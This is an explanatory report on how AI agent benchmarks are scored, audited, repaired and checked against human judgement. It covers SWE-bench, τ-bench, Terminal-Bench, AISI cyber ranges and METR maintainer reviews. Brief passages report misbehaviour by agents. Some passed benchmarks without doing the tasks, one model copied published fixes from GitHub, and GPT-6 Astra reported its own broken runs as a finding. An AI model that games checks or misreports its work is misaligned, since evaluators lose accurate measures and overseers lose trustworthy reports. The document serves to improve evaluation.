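Specific criteria help model graders with long tasks too. *Grounded Checklist Partial Credit* describes Odysseys, a benchmark of long web tasks. Verdicts on its checkpoints agreed with people's judgements more closely than a model's overall judgement of the attempt did. The paper's own method lets the grader abstain when the record does not contain enough evidence for a verdict.

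### When two agents change places

The simplest safeguard is to report the share of tasks completed next to the partial score, because the two can rank agents differently. Suppose agent A either finishes a task or gets nowhere, while agent B always does most of the work and never finishes:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of task 1 done | 100% | 80% |
| Share of task 2 done | 100% | 80% |
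| Share of task 3 done | 0% | 70% |
| Share of task 4 done | 0% | 70% |
| **Tasks completed** | **50%** | **0%** |
| **Average share done** | **50%** | **75%** |
| **Score with TheAgentCompany's bonus** | **50%** | **38%** |

Agent B has a much higher average share, but the bonus puts agent A ahead again. Which agent is more useful depends on who finishes the work. Someone who checks and completes every draft may prefer B, but a company that wants to hand over whole tasks gets nothing from B.

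*OSWorld 2.0* reports a real but less extreme case. When the models could request several actions at once, Claude Opus 4.7 completed 18.2% of the tasks and had a partial score of 48.9%. GPT-5.5 completed 13.0% but had a partial score of 49.5%, using about a quarter as many output tokens. The partial scores are too close to show that GPT-5.5 makes more progress, and the completion gap is only about six tasks. The results still suggest that the two models get about equally far and that Opus 4.7 is better at finishing.

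Partial scores can also depend on the grader. *Bank-World* ran every model eight times on each of 25 conversational tasks and graded the attempts with two different models. Anthropic's Opus had the highest rate of full passes under both graders, but the highest average score under only one. Under the other, Google's Gemini led by 0.571 to 0.566. With so few tasks, none of the differences between models on them was conclusive.

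### Long tasks and cyber ranges in 2026

Evaluations of long tasks now commonly publish both a completion rate and a partial score. The best agent on *OSWorld 2.0*, using Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6% of the tasks and had a partial score of 54.8%. Completion is the benchmark's main result. No model in the breakdown by task length completed any task that takes a person more than 163 minutes, although partial scores on the longest tasks stayed high. The benchmark's developers conclude that letting models use more tokens mostly increases partial progress rather than the number of finished tasks. The comparison between models supports this conclusion less clearly, since Opus 4.8 used six times as many output tokens as GPT-5.5 and led it by about 5 points on the partial score and 8 on completion.

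*Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026) uses programs to check the subtasks of long command-line tasks. Attempts by 17 models took an average of 89 minutes and cost about $11 each, so recording only a fail would give little information for the money. The subtask scores show that many agents made real progress before running out of time. Others stopped early because they had not checked their work properly.

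UK AISI uses partial progress to measure how dangerous a model could be. Its *cyber ranges* are simulated company networks that an agent has to break into in stages. One of them, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* charts the average number of steps each model completed over ten attempts, with named milestones marked. GLM-5.2, a model whose weights anyone can download, matched Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. It got about as far overall as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released less than seven months before GLM-5.2.

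A count of full solves could not have supported that comparison. No model completed The Last Ones until Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, so every earlier model would have scored 0. Partial progress also matters more here than in the refund task, because an intruder who controls half a network can already do damage. But reaching step 16 does not mean an agent has done half the difficult work, since one hard step can stop a model that would manage all the others. AISI adds that the step count does not show whether a model stalled because it lacked the skill for the next step or because it could not keep a long plan going.

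Once models begin to finish long tasks, the number of full solves becomes more informative. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview solved The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 solved it in 3 of 10. The newer Mythos Preview was also the first model to solve a second range, Cooling Tower, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

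AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) gave results for AISI's hardest range so far. Zero Energy has stronger defences and no deliberately planted way in, so its designers could not score a run simply by counting steps along a planned route. With their cyber safeguards switched off, both Astra models solved it in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it, so a pass-or-fail score was enough to separate it from the Astra models.

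## Audits that found errors in hidden tests and state checks, 2024 to 2026

Pass rates and partial scores are reliable only if the checks behind them are right. Designers usually test a scorer before release, but mostly with solutions they thought of. In 2024, evaluators began rechecking published benchmarks task by task. They have audited SWE-bench and its hidden tests more often than most other benchmarks.

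### How 1,699 tasks became 500

In 2024, OpenAI had 93 developers who knew Python review 1,699 tasks chosen at random from the full set of 2,294. Three developers separately rated each task from 0 to 3 on two possible faults: a description too vague to work from, and FAIL_TO_PASS tests that would reject valid solutions. A rating of 2 or 3 from any one developer was enough to remove the task.

By this rule, 38.3% of the tasks had vague descriptions and 61.1% had unfair tests. OpenAI removed 68.3% of the tasks for these and other faults. From the remaining tasks, about 540, it picked 500 for SWE-bench Verified, including as many of the longer ones as it could.

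One faulty task comes from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. A user reports that a function ignores its "copy" setting. The hidden test requires the function to print a warning with the exact wording that the project's developers had settled on while discussing the pull request. The model is given only the user's report, so it would have to guess that wording.

The 68.3% probably overstates how many tasks were unfair. If each developer independently flagged one sound task in ten by mistake, the rule would throw out 27% of the sound tasks (1 − 0.9³). OpenAI accepted losing some sound tasks to be more confident that the remaining ones were fair. Scores rose within each level of difficulty, which suggests that the review removed impossible tasks and did not simply make the test easier.

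The developers mainly looked for tests that fail correct patches. They could report tests that were too easy to satisfy, but only in an optional comment, so the review gave less protection against false passes. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study that found insufficient tests in 5.2% of the Verified tasks.

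### Tests that are too strict or too broad

OpenAI audited the Verified set again in February 2026. It chose 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each one, and another team rechecked every problem they reported. They found material faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks, or 82:

| Fault | Share of the 138 | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Tests too strict | 35.5% | 49 |
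| Tests too broad | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other | 5.1% | 7 |

A test is too strict if it accepts only solutions written in a particular way. In a task from the code checker pylint, a user wants a diagram tool to show the types declared in a program. The developer's fix happened to add a function called "get_annotation", and the hidden test file imports that function by name. If a model solves the problem without a function of that name, the import fails and Python can't run any test in the file. SWE-bench's developers had tried to filter out such tasks in 2023, but this one got past both their filter and the 2024 review.

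OpenAI calls a test too broad if it checks for behavior that the task description doesn't ask for. One task from the algebra program SymPy describes only one fault, that a function for solving equations in modular arithmetic misses the solution 0. The original pull request fixed this and two other reported faults, and its tests cover all three. Models often fixed the described fault but failed the tests for the other two.

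Both kinds of test fail correct solutions, but they need different fixes. The pylint test should check the finished diagram, whatever the function is called. The SymPy task needs either a fuller description or fewer tests.

The 59.4% applies only to tasks that a strong model had trouble with. Unfair tests make models fail, so they are more common among these tasks than in the full set. The 82 tasks are 16.4% of all 500, which is a minimum because nobody audited the other 362. Those are less likely to have tests that reject correct patches, since o3 passed them consistently, but some may have tests that accept incorrect patches.

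### When a model remembers the answer

Claude Fable 5 reportedly scored 95% a few months later, which allows at most 25 failures, so it must have passed at least 57 of the 82 faulty tasks. If all 82 had been impossible, no model could have scored above 83.6%. Either the model guessed many of the unstated requirements correctly or it had already learned them.

OpenAI found evidence that models sometimes have information about hidden-test requirements that the task descriptions don't state explicitly. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one task, from the web framework Django, the tests require a parameter called "edit_only" that is not explicitly requested in the description. GPT-5.2's visible reasoning included the fact that Django had introduced this parameter around version 4.1, which the project's release notes confirm.

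*Contamination* means that a model was trained on a test's questions or answers. SWE-bench is especially exposed because its tasks come from popular public projects. OpenAI looked for contamination by having GPT-5 question three other models about each task for up to 15 turns, while a judge model rated how much they revealed. GPT-5.2 reproduced one fix exactly from a fragment of the issue. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a code comment word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash recited a task's description and fix from little more than its ID. OpenAI published examples but no overall rate, so the effect on scores remains unknown.

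No scorer can correct for remembered fixes by inspecting the patch, because they work as well as fixes the model worked out. Unfair tests make the problem worse. If two models are equally good at programming but one remembers the hidden details of half the 82 faulty tasks, that model could gain 41 passes, or 8.2 percentage points, on tasks where skill helps little.

### The audit of SWE-bench Pro

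SWE-bench Pro, which OpenAI recommended as the successor, has longer tasks and seemed less contaminated. OpenAI also audited it and published the results between February and October 2026. By then, the best score on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

According to OpenAI, an automatic filter analyzed the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. These tasks then went through two separate reviews. In one, agents based on OpenAI's Codex ran tests and inspected the project's code, and a researcher made the final decision. This review classified 200 of the 731 tasks as broken (27.4%). In the other, five experienced engineers reviewed each task and formed a view before they saw the filter's analysis. They judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI based its estimate of about 30% on these two results.

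Some faults made the benchmark too hard. Tests required details of one particular implementation, and instructions omitted requirements or were misleading. Other tests checked too little, so incomplete patches could pass. The engineers identified this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agents did so in 4.1%. A score on SWE-bench Pro can therefore be too high or too low, so a single correction for "30% broken" would be meaningless.

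Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so the true share could be higher. When OpenAI withdrew its recommendation, it blamed the source of the tasks, because developers write issues and tests for colleagues who can ask questions, and a test written for one particular change may reject other valid solutions.

### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

Audits also found similar errors outside programming. The *Agentic Benchmark Checklist*, a set of guidelines from 2025, gives two requirements for a sound task. *Task validity* means that an agent can solve the task exactly when it has the ability the task is meant to measure. The cancellation task would fail this requirement if the shop's database contained no order 118. *Outcome validity* means that the scorer reports success exactly when the agent has done the task, so a check that ignores order 119 does not meet it.

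The checklist's developers applied it to ten benchmarks, including SWE-bench, GAIA, Cybench and MLE-bench. Seven had problems with task validity and seven with outcome validity, and none met every criterion for reporting its results. These are some of the errors they measured:

| Benchmark | Fault | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline tasks | An agent that does nothing passes every task where it should change nothing | Do-nothing agent scores 38% |
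| WebArena | Text checks ignore irrelevant additions, and a model grader accepts an empty reply instead of "N/A" | Scores 1.4 to 5.2% too high |
| OSWorld, Chrome tasks | Websites had changed, which broke 13 of 46 tasks | One agent's score 28 points too low |
| KernelBench | Test inputs vary in value but never in shape or memory layout | Correctness about 31% too high |

KernelBench tests whether models can write fast programs for graphics chips. It compares each program's output with a reference program's on random inputs, much as EvalPlus does for ordinary functions. But a program can handle one input shape correctly and fail on every other, so testing more random inputs of the same shape adds very little to the check.

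The OSWorld figure of 28% looks like an upper limit. It is the share of broken tasks, 13 of 46, so the loss would be that large only if the agent, UI-TARS, would have passed all 13.

### Why doing nothing could pass

In 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks, the customer asks for something the agent cannot or must not do, so the correct final database is the same as the starting one. An agent that never replies also leaves the database unchanged, so it passes the database comparison. τ-bench also requires certain facts in the agent's replies, but some tasks list none, and the silent agent passes those of the 38% that don't.

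The do-nothing agent passes 19 of the 50 airline tasks. An agent that passes 25 tasks scores 50%, but if those include the 19 that needed no change, it completed only 6 of the 31 tasks that required work, or 19%. The shop tasks are much less affected because only 6% of them need no change.

A *do-nothing baseline* is the score of an agent that takes no action, comparable to the 25% that blind guessing earns on four-option questions. It takes almost no effort to measure, and readers need it to interpret the results. Subtracting it from every agent's score, however, would take away credit that some agents earn by refusing for good reasons. Reporting separate scores for tasks that require a change and tasks that require a refusal avoids this problem.

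### Which benchmarks have been repaired

τ-bench's developer, the company Sierra, has included many fixes suggested by users to the airline, shop and telecom tasks in τ³-bench. Barres, who worked on the benchmark, dates the release to 18 March 2026. Correcting a task's stored answer does not by itself stop a silent agent from passing when the right answer is to change nothing, so the do-nothing baseline is still worth measuring.

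Princeton researchers kept only 26 of τ-bench's 50 original airline tasks. According to *Benchmark: τ-bench (airline, clean)*, the faults in the others included wrong passenger details, vague requests and dates that had already passed. Some stored answers broke the airline's own policy, for instance by cancelling flights that the agent was not allowed to cancel, so an agent that followed the policy would have failed those tasks.

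*Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* describes WebArena-Verified, whose developers checked WebArena's tasks and answers and replaced its scoring with fixed rules that always give the same verdict on the same result. OSWorld's developers released OSWorld-Verified in 2025, which Wang and colleagues list as a more reliable subset. The checklist's developers repaired CVE-Bench, a security benchmark whose scorer had counted signs of an attempted attack as proof that the attack worked. The repairs reduced the overestimate of performance by 33%.

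SWE-bench Pro has two repaired versions. According to *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026), *SWE-Bench Pro Verified* started from 119 tasks with publicly reported problems and revised 102 of them, 75 because the tests were too narrow. For *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 731 tasks, repaired 391 and discarded 89, leaving 642.

In total, Dan and colleagues changed or removed 480 tasks, or 66% of the benchmark, but not all of these were broken. For 223 of the repaired tasks, the only task-specific change was to the grading files, such as making the tests run only on the relevant part of a project. Another 15 had rewording or extra detail that fixed no defect. The most common fault in the instructions was leaving out a requirement that the tests enforced. This affected 141 tasks, of which Dan and colleagues repaired 119.

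Claude Opus 5 solves 99.4% of the repaired set, or all but about four tasks. Errors in the tasks may explain much of the earlier gap to 100%, but other changes could also have raised the score. The models are newer, some difficult tasks are gone, and the instructions now give more detail.

### Testing the scorer with known results

Dan and colleagues call a task valid if every solution that satisfies the instruction passes and every other solution fails. Nobody can test every solution, but a designer can choose a few whose correct verdict is known. For order 118, a useful set would be:

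| Attempt | Correct verdict | Fault it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Reference solution | pass | task is impossible or the shop is broken |
| Agent does nothing | fail | check accepts the starting state |
| Order 119 also cancelled | fail | check ignores other orders |
| Order 118 cancelled, no refund | fail | check reads only the order's status |
| Refund paid twice, card at $90 | fail | check only asks whether the balance rose |
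| Refund first, cancellation second | pass | check demands one sequence of steps |

Running the reference solution catches tasks that have stopped working, and evaluators should repeat it after release because websites and software packages change. But it does little to show whether the tests are too strict, since designers often derive them from that solution. The pylint developer's own patch, for example, passes the pylint tests. Running a do-nothing agent catches the fault in τ-bench. On all 642 tasks in SWE-Bench Pro V2, the reference patch passes and an empty patch fails.

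The middle rows are *negative cases*, near misses that should fail. Guan and colleagues include them in the specification of every ComponentBench task. Designers can only list mistakes they think of, so agents' real failed attempts are worth adding too.

*AGIBenchmark* also used another, separately written scorer to catch programming mistakes in the first. The second scorer recalculated whether each of the 1,080 attempts had reached the goal. This does not replace the known results, because both scorers can be based on the same misunderstanding of the task.

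### Keeping answers and tests out of reach

Checking a scorer against known results shows how it handles ordinary attempts, but an agent may also come across the answer or affect the scoring. In April 2026, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, showed that agents could pass eight well-known agent benchmarks without doing the tasks. The remedy is to separate the agent from everything that determines its score.

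Dan and colleagues did this by removing the later history of each project from the container, so that it no longer held the fix. They also restricted the sandbox's network access, so that it can connect only to the model while the agent works. Afterwards, the harness saves the agent's patch, applies it to a fresh copy of the project and runs the tests there, so nothing the agent changed outside the patch can affect the result. Before the network restriction, one model had copied the published solution on 351 of the tasks it solved. Once GitHub was blocked, it solved only 237 of those tasks.

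The same principle applies to other kinds of task. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) has agents improve machine-learning models without access to the final test data. A separate agent computes the scores with a standard program, never with scoring code written by the agent under test. Guan and colleagues had to hide ComponentBench's target values within the task pages, so they also scan all 2,910 pages for leftover labels that might reveal an answer.

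An agent separated from the internet can't look up documentation as a programmer would. Separation also can't undo contamination, because a model that memorised the fix in training can still use it in the sandbox.

### Writing tests for the request

The remaining defence is to base the tests on what the user asked for. Dan and colleagues required the instruction to state every behaviour that a hidden test checks, without saying how the original developer programmed it.

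In one task, the instruction told the agent to use the name of an app's folder when no better name was available. Two of the tested agents reported "Sample.app", as instructed, but the test expected "Sample" because the original patch removed the ".app" ending. The repaired instruction mentions the removal. Tasks were discarded when their tests depended on the internal design of the original patch, since explaining the design would have given away the solution.

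They also discarded tasks whose tests were too weak. One task requires a cache, which stores data for quick reuse, but its tests only cover what happens when something goes wrong, so a cache that never stores anything passes.

An engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the reference patch tested whether each repaired instruction was sufficient by writing a solution from it. A repair was kept only if that solution passed the hidden tests. This is a much better test of fairness than checking that the reference solution passes, because the engineer has the same information as the agent. But one person's success does not prove that the tests accept every valid approach, and the work is slow. Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours reviewing the flags that audits had raised on 200 tasks, about two hours per task.

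Adding a requirement to the instruction is usually easier than rewriting the test, but it can make the task less natural. For example, a real user would rarely specify the exact text of an error message. When the exact text doesn't matter, it is better to rewrite the test to accept any clear message.

### How repairs change scores and rankings

Terminal-Bench 2.1, released on 6 May 2026, fixed 28 of the benchmark's 89 tasks, even though both people and models had reviewed the previous version before its release (Terminal-Bench, 2026). Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) traced the causes in *Benchmarks as Software*. In 16 of the 28 tasks, the instruction and the tests did not match. For example, one task asked for a faster database query, but its test also required the database file to stay byte-for-byte identical, which the instruction had not mentioned. Twelve tasks had broken because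 software or websites changed, and eight had problems with memory, time or other resources. Some tasks had more than one fault.

They then ran 19 agents on both versions. Most scores rose. Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code gained the most, 12.1 points, and climbed three places. The overall order hardly changed (rank correlation 0.958, where 1 means an identical order). The two weakest agents lost accuracy. Nineteen of the repaired tasks were hard, so agents that rarely solve hard tasks had little to gain. The old leaderboard was therefore adequate for telling strong agents from weak ones, but not for choosing between close competitors.

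The time limit also affected scores. More than half of the failed attempts on the new version ran out of time. Allowing more time closed a 20-point gap between harnesses running GPT-5.4 and reduced a 30-point gap for GPT-5.4 mini to 5 points, so under the normal limit those comparisons had largely measured speed. For the repaired tasks, Buchanan and colleagues set limits that give the reference solution and the tests at least 1.5 times the resources they need.

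Changing a benchmark makes old and new scores incomparable unless someone reruns the agents. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) proposes a norm of "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Under this norm, a leaderboard would publish its scores alongside audit results, the hidden requirements that tests assume, checks for leaked answers and a second score on any cleaner subset.

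### Audits by models

Reviewing tasks by hand is expensive, so in 2026 several groups had models review them first. Wang and colleagues' Auto Benchmark Audit gives an agent a task's instruction, environment and tests, and asks it to identify specific faults and cite the files that prove them. They ran it with Claude Opus 4.7 on 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. It reported major faults in 25.7% of the tasks, ranging from 13.2% in mathematics to 42.2% in safety benchmarks. It also flagged the pylint and SymPy tasks without access to OpenAI's post about them.

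People who checked 56 of the major findings fully agreed with 73% and at least partly agreed with 91%. The 25.7% is therefore an estimate of suspicious tasks, some of which are fine. The audit also misses faults. Wang and colleagues split the repairs that Terminal-Bench's own maintainers proposed into 21 separate issues, and the audit had clearly identified 14 of them.

Leaving out the flagged tasks raised average scores on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench by almost 10%. The increase alone is weak evidence that the flags are right, and less convincing than the manual check, because dropping any group of tasks that models often fail raises the average.

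In *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a similar tool, BenchGuard, on scientific tasks. It found 12 defects in ScienceAgentBench that the benchmark's developers later confirmed, although nine subject experts had taken part in the original reviews. In one task, the instruction names one data file but the reference solution reads a different one. In another, the agent has to write drugs as chemical formulas in a text notation, but the scorer checks for their ordinary names.

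Experts had independently corrected 24 issues in 50 tasks from the biology benchmark BIXBench. Five models together found 20 of them for less than $15, while the best single model found 13. But the five produced 383 findings, many of them duplicates or minor, and an expert still has to sort through them. The models also flagged some things the experts had missed. In one task, the reference program leaves out two samples not mentioned in the instruction, and all five models flagged this. Tu and colleagues think experts overlook such steps because they know the reason for them.

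Auditors' scores also depend on what counts as a success. If any flag on a faulty task counts as a detection, an auditor that flags every task will find 100% of the faulty ones, and a flag raised for the wrong reason counts even though it is little help to whoever has to repair the task. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* describes a test of auditors, Task Verification Bench, which showed that this way of counting overstates the share of faults found by up to 54 percentage points.

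Buchanan and colleagues' own auditing process, which also used models, flagged 71.4% of the tasks repaired in Terminal-Bench 2.1, and 57.1% of the tasks it flagged were repaired. These percentages are consistent with 35 flagged tasks, 20 of which were among the 28 repaired. The process had helped to choose the repairs, so an independent test might give lower figures. Claude Code and Codex agreed well on which kind of fault each task had, but cheaper models were poor at recognising tasks broken by outside changes. Rerunning the reference solution finds such tasks more reliably.

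*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) re-examined failed attempts from five benchmarks and found that 15.3% of the fail verdicts were wrong, mostly because the scorer had rejected acceptable work. For the original WebArena, the scorer was wrong in 5 of 23 cases (21.7%), though with so few cases the true rate could be from about 10% to 42%. Auditors also need the agent's screenshots to catch some of these errors. Without them, one model auditor found 8 wrongly failed attempts instead of 14, and another found 6 instead of 10.

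## Human judgement of finished work, 2025 to 2026

A repaired test checks for what the task description specifies, but few descriptions cover everything the recipient cares about. Software maintainers also want code they can read and extend later. A client who orders a logo wants it to look professional, which no simple program can check. Starting in 2025, several groups had people judge agents' finished work by the standard they would apply to a colleague or a contractor.

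### Working code that nobody would merge

METR's *Research Update* (2025) compared automatic scoring with human judgement on the same work. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 issues from two large open-source projects, stdlib-js and hypothesis. The issues had taken the projects' developers 1.3 hours on average. The agent did not see the developers' tests, and its code passed them in 38% of attempts.

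The researchers then read one attempt at each of 15 issues and judged whether the project could merge it as it stood. None of the 15 qualified, although four had passed every test. These are the faults they found:

| Fault | Attempts that failed the tests (11) | Attempts that passed (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Agent wrote too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
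| Documentation missing or below standard | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or type errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems of code quality | 64% | 50% |

The two columns differ little below the first row, so in this small sample, passing the tests was almost no evidence about the rest of the work.

One task was to write a function that cuts a piece out of a text and treats each emoji as a single character. The agent's function did the same as the developer's, but it was longer, did not use a counting function already in the project, and checked its inputs unnecessarily. The agent's tests and documentation were also inadequate. METR estimated that a person would need 15 minutes to fix all this. For the four attempts that passed the tests, the average estimate was 26 minutes, about a third of the time the original task took, so the agent's work had some value even though the project could not use it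 unchanged.

There were only four such attempts, so the true share of passing patches that a project could merge might still be as high as half. Both projects are also unusually strict about documentation and tests, and the reviewers were METR's researchers, not the people who decide what to merge.

### The maintainer study of March 2026

For its larger study, published in March 2026, METR recruited four maintainers from three of the 12 projects behind SWE-bench Verified: two from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest. They reviewed 296 patches by five models, the newest of which were GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Of these, 265 had passed the hidden tests. The other 31 had failed, and METR used them separately to look for false fails.

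The maintainers worked on GitHub and reviewed each patch much as they would any pull request. They could not run the project's automatic checks, so METR told them the patches had passed a set of tests. It also asked them to overlook missing tests, because nobody had told the agents to write any. The maintainers did not know who or what had written each patch. They either accepted each patch or requested changes, and gave their main reason.

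Maintainers can be inconsistent, so METR also gave them 47 of the original human patches, all of which the projects had merged at the time. They accepted only 68%. METR treated that figure as the human baseline and scaled the models' results to it:

adjusted merge rate = share of tasks with an accepted patch / 0.68

A model with accepted patches on 34% of the tasks therefore gets 50%. Patches that failed the tests counted as rejected.

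The adjusted merge rate was on average 24.2 percentage points below the automatic score. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. Together, these two figures imply the following averages for the five models:

| Measure | Average |
|---|---|
| Patch passes the hidden tests | 58% |
| Maintainers accept it | 23% |
| Maintainers accept it, adjusted for the human baseline | 33% |

METR summarizes the result as maintainers rejecting roughly half of the patches that pass, even after the adjustment, but the share is a little over 40% by these averages.

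The size of the gap depends heavily on the baseline, which comes from 47 patches. The baseline's 95% interval is about 54% to 80%, and the formula gives a gap of 15 to 29 points over that range. The maintainers may also have recognised some of the human patches from their projects' history, which would make the baseline too high and the gap too large.

Some of the rejected patches solved the problem but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions, which the tests were never meant to detect. Others broke code elsewhere in the project or did not fix the reported problem. Audits of SWE-bench had already traced such false passes to weak tests.

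The mix of these reasons varied by model, which a single pass rate would not have shown. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed far more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers also found more cases where a passing patch did not do its main job. Claude Opus 4 had fewer test failures and more patches whose only fault was poor code quality, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly improved on code quality. GPT-5 wrote clearly worse code than the Anthropic models by the maintainers' standards.

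The maintainers would rarely have accepted a patch that failed the tests. The 31 failing patches covered 27 issues, and the maintainers would have accepted a failing patch on only one of those issues. METR did not choose these patches at random, so this is only a rough check.

METR also estimated the task length, in human working time, at which each model succeeds half the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was about 50 minutes when judged by the tests and 8 minutes when judged by the maintainers' decisions. Both estimates are imprecise because most SWE-bench tasks are of similar length, but the difference between them is large. The evidence that merge rates are improving more slowly than test scores is much weaker, and it largely disappears when the comparison includes only models that were the best available at release.

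The agents in the study submitted each patch only once, while a human developer usually gets comments and tries again. METR expects that better instructions could remove many of the faults, so it does not present the gap as a limit on what the models can do. The models tested are also about a year older than those of late 2026, and newer ones may have narrowed the gap.

### Freelance projects judged as a client would

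Unlike software projects, most freelance work has no tests to compare with human judgement. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 projects that professionals had already completed, mostly for clients on the freelance platform Upwork. The projects include architecture, product design, game development and audio production. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. Each project comes with the client's brief, the input files and the professional's finished work.

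Mazeika and colleagues first tried a detailed rubric for every project. They found that a design could satisfy each item on the list and still fall below professional standards, so they switched to an overall judgement. An evaluator reads the brief, compares the AI's work with the professional's and chooses one of three verdicts:

1. The AI's work is worse, and a reasonable client would not accept it.
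2. It meets the brief as well as the professional's work, and a reasonable client would accept it.
3. It is acceptable and better overall than the professional's work.

Three evaluators judge each project independently, and the majority decides. The *automation rate* is the share of projects that receive the second or third verdict.

In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%, or about six projects. Many failures were obvious, such as an 8-second video when the brief asked for 8 minutes. Across all agents, 35.7% of deliverables were incomplete and 17.6% included corrupted files. Automation rates near zero could hardly separate the agents, so evaluators also compared pairs of AI deliverables to see which came closer to meeting the brief.

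These comparisons give each agent a rating on a scale where the human professionals are set at 1,000. Manus scored 509, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored lowest at 411. Newer models generally ranked above older ones, so the ratings showed progress that was not visible in the automation rate. The index leaves out work that involves talking to the client or working in a team, so even an automation rate of 100% would not mean that AI could do all freelance work.

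### Blind comparison by experts in the same occupation

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) presents OpenAI's benchmark of professional work. Its 1,320 tasks come from 44 occupations, including law, nursing and engineering, and take an experienced professional seven hours on average. For 220 of the tasks, experts from the same occupation read the request and reference files, then ranked two or more unlabelled pieces of finished work and explained their choices.

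Claude Opus 4.1 did best on GDPval. The experts rated its work as good as or better than the human's in 47.6% of comparisons. This result appeared in the same month as the 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index, which also compares AI work with a professional's. Differences between the tasks explain much of the gap. GDPval's tasks include all the context the model needs, and many end in a document, spreadsheet or slides. The Remote Labor Index uses whole projects that took four times as long on average, and many require video, 3D models or working games.

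A ranking also combines several qualities. Claude Opus 4.1 stood out for layout and formatting, and GPT-5 for accuracy and following instructions. When Patwardhan and colleagues prompted GPT-5 to check its work carefully, including by viewing its files as images, its win rate rose by 5 points. An expert's preference doesn't show whether the losing piece was usable, whereas the three verdicts of the Remote Labor Index do.

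### An employer's standard

The research group Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work, such as planning experiments, designing graphics and drafting short articles. In the October 2026 round, it gave six models 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Epoch used rubrics that listed the points on which it would judge an employee, and only a score of 100% would mean that it could hand the task over to a model (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

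Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with 65%. Hong and colleagues stress that this does not mean the models were 65% of the way to doing the job, because they may have met the easier items. For example, in a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output length limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported those failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. A rubric can give credit for running the experiment and writing it up even though the main conclusion would mislead a reader.

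The November round included newer models. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two score about the same on Epoch's index of ordinary benchmarks. Two Claude models reached the level Epoch would expect of a contractor when they analysed a data centre. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings.

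Before the October round, Epoch removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try. Epoch now partly automates that work. If evaluators drop tasks once models can do them, the finding that "none met the standard on any task" will stay true longer than it would on a fixed list.

### Measuring how far reviewers agree

If two experts often disagree about the same piece of work, a verdict from either one is weak evidence. Patwardhan and colleagues gave each comparison a value *H* of 1 if the expert preferred the AI's work, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if the expert preferred the human's. For two experts who judged the same pair:

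agreement = 1 − |*H*₁ − *H*₂|

Identical verdicts count as 1, opposite verdicts as 0, and a tie paired with a preference as 0.5. The experts' agreement averaged 71% across all the work.

That is less impressive than it sounds, because two people who picked among the three verdicts at random would get 56% by this formula. However, a win rate averages hundreds of comparisons, which mostly cancels out random differences between experts but not tastes they share, such as a preference for a particular style of slide.

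The Remote Labor Index reports that evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time on whether the AI's work was acceptable, but nearly all of the work was unacceptable. Two evaluators who each passed a random 3% of projects would agree 94.2% of the time. The figure therefore shows that evaluators agreed about the many clear failures, but it is weak evidence of whether they agreed on the few successes. If agents passed 40% of the projects, evaluators passing projects at random at that rate would agree only 52% of the time, and 94% agreement would be strong evidence that the evaluators judged consistently.

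Comparisons between two AI deliverables show the evaluators' consistency more clearly. Evaluators chose the same one of three verdicts 56.9% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance, and picked opposite winners in only 5.9% of cases. Most of their disagreements were about whether either deliverable was better.

### Slow reviews and recognisable work

Expert review takes far more work than running tests. For GDPval, each model made three attempts at each of the 220 tasks, and three experts graded every attempt, for a total of 1,980 comparisons per model. Each comparison took over an hour, so grading one model would take a full-time expert about a year.

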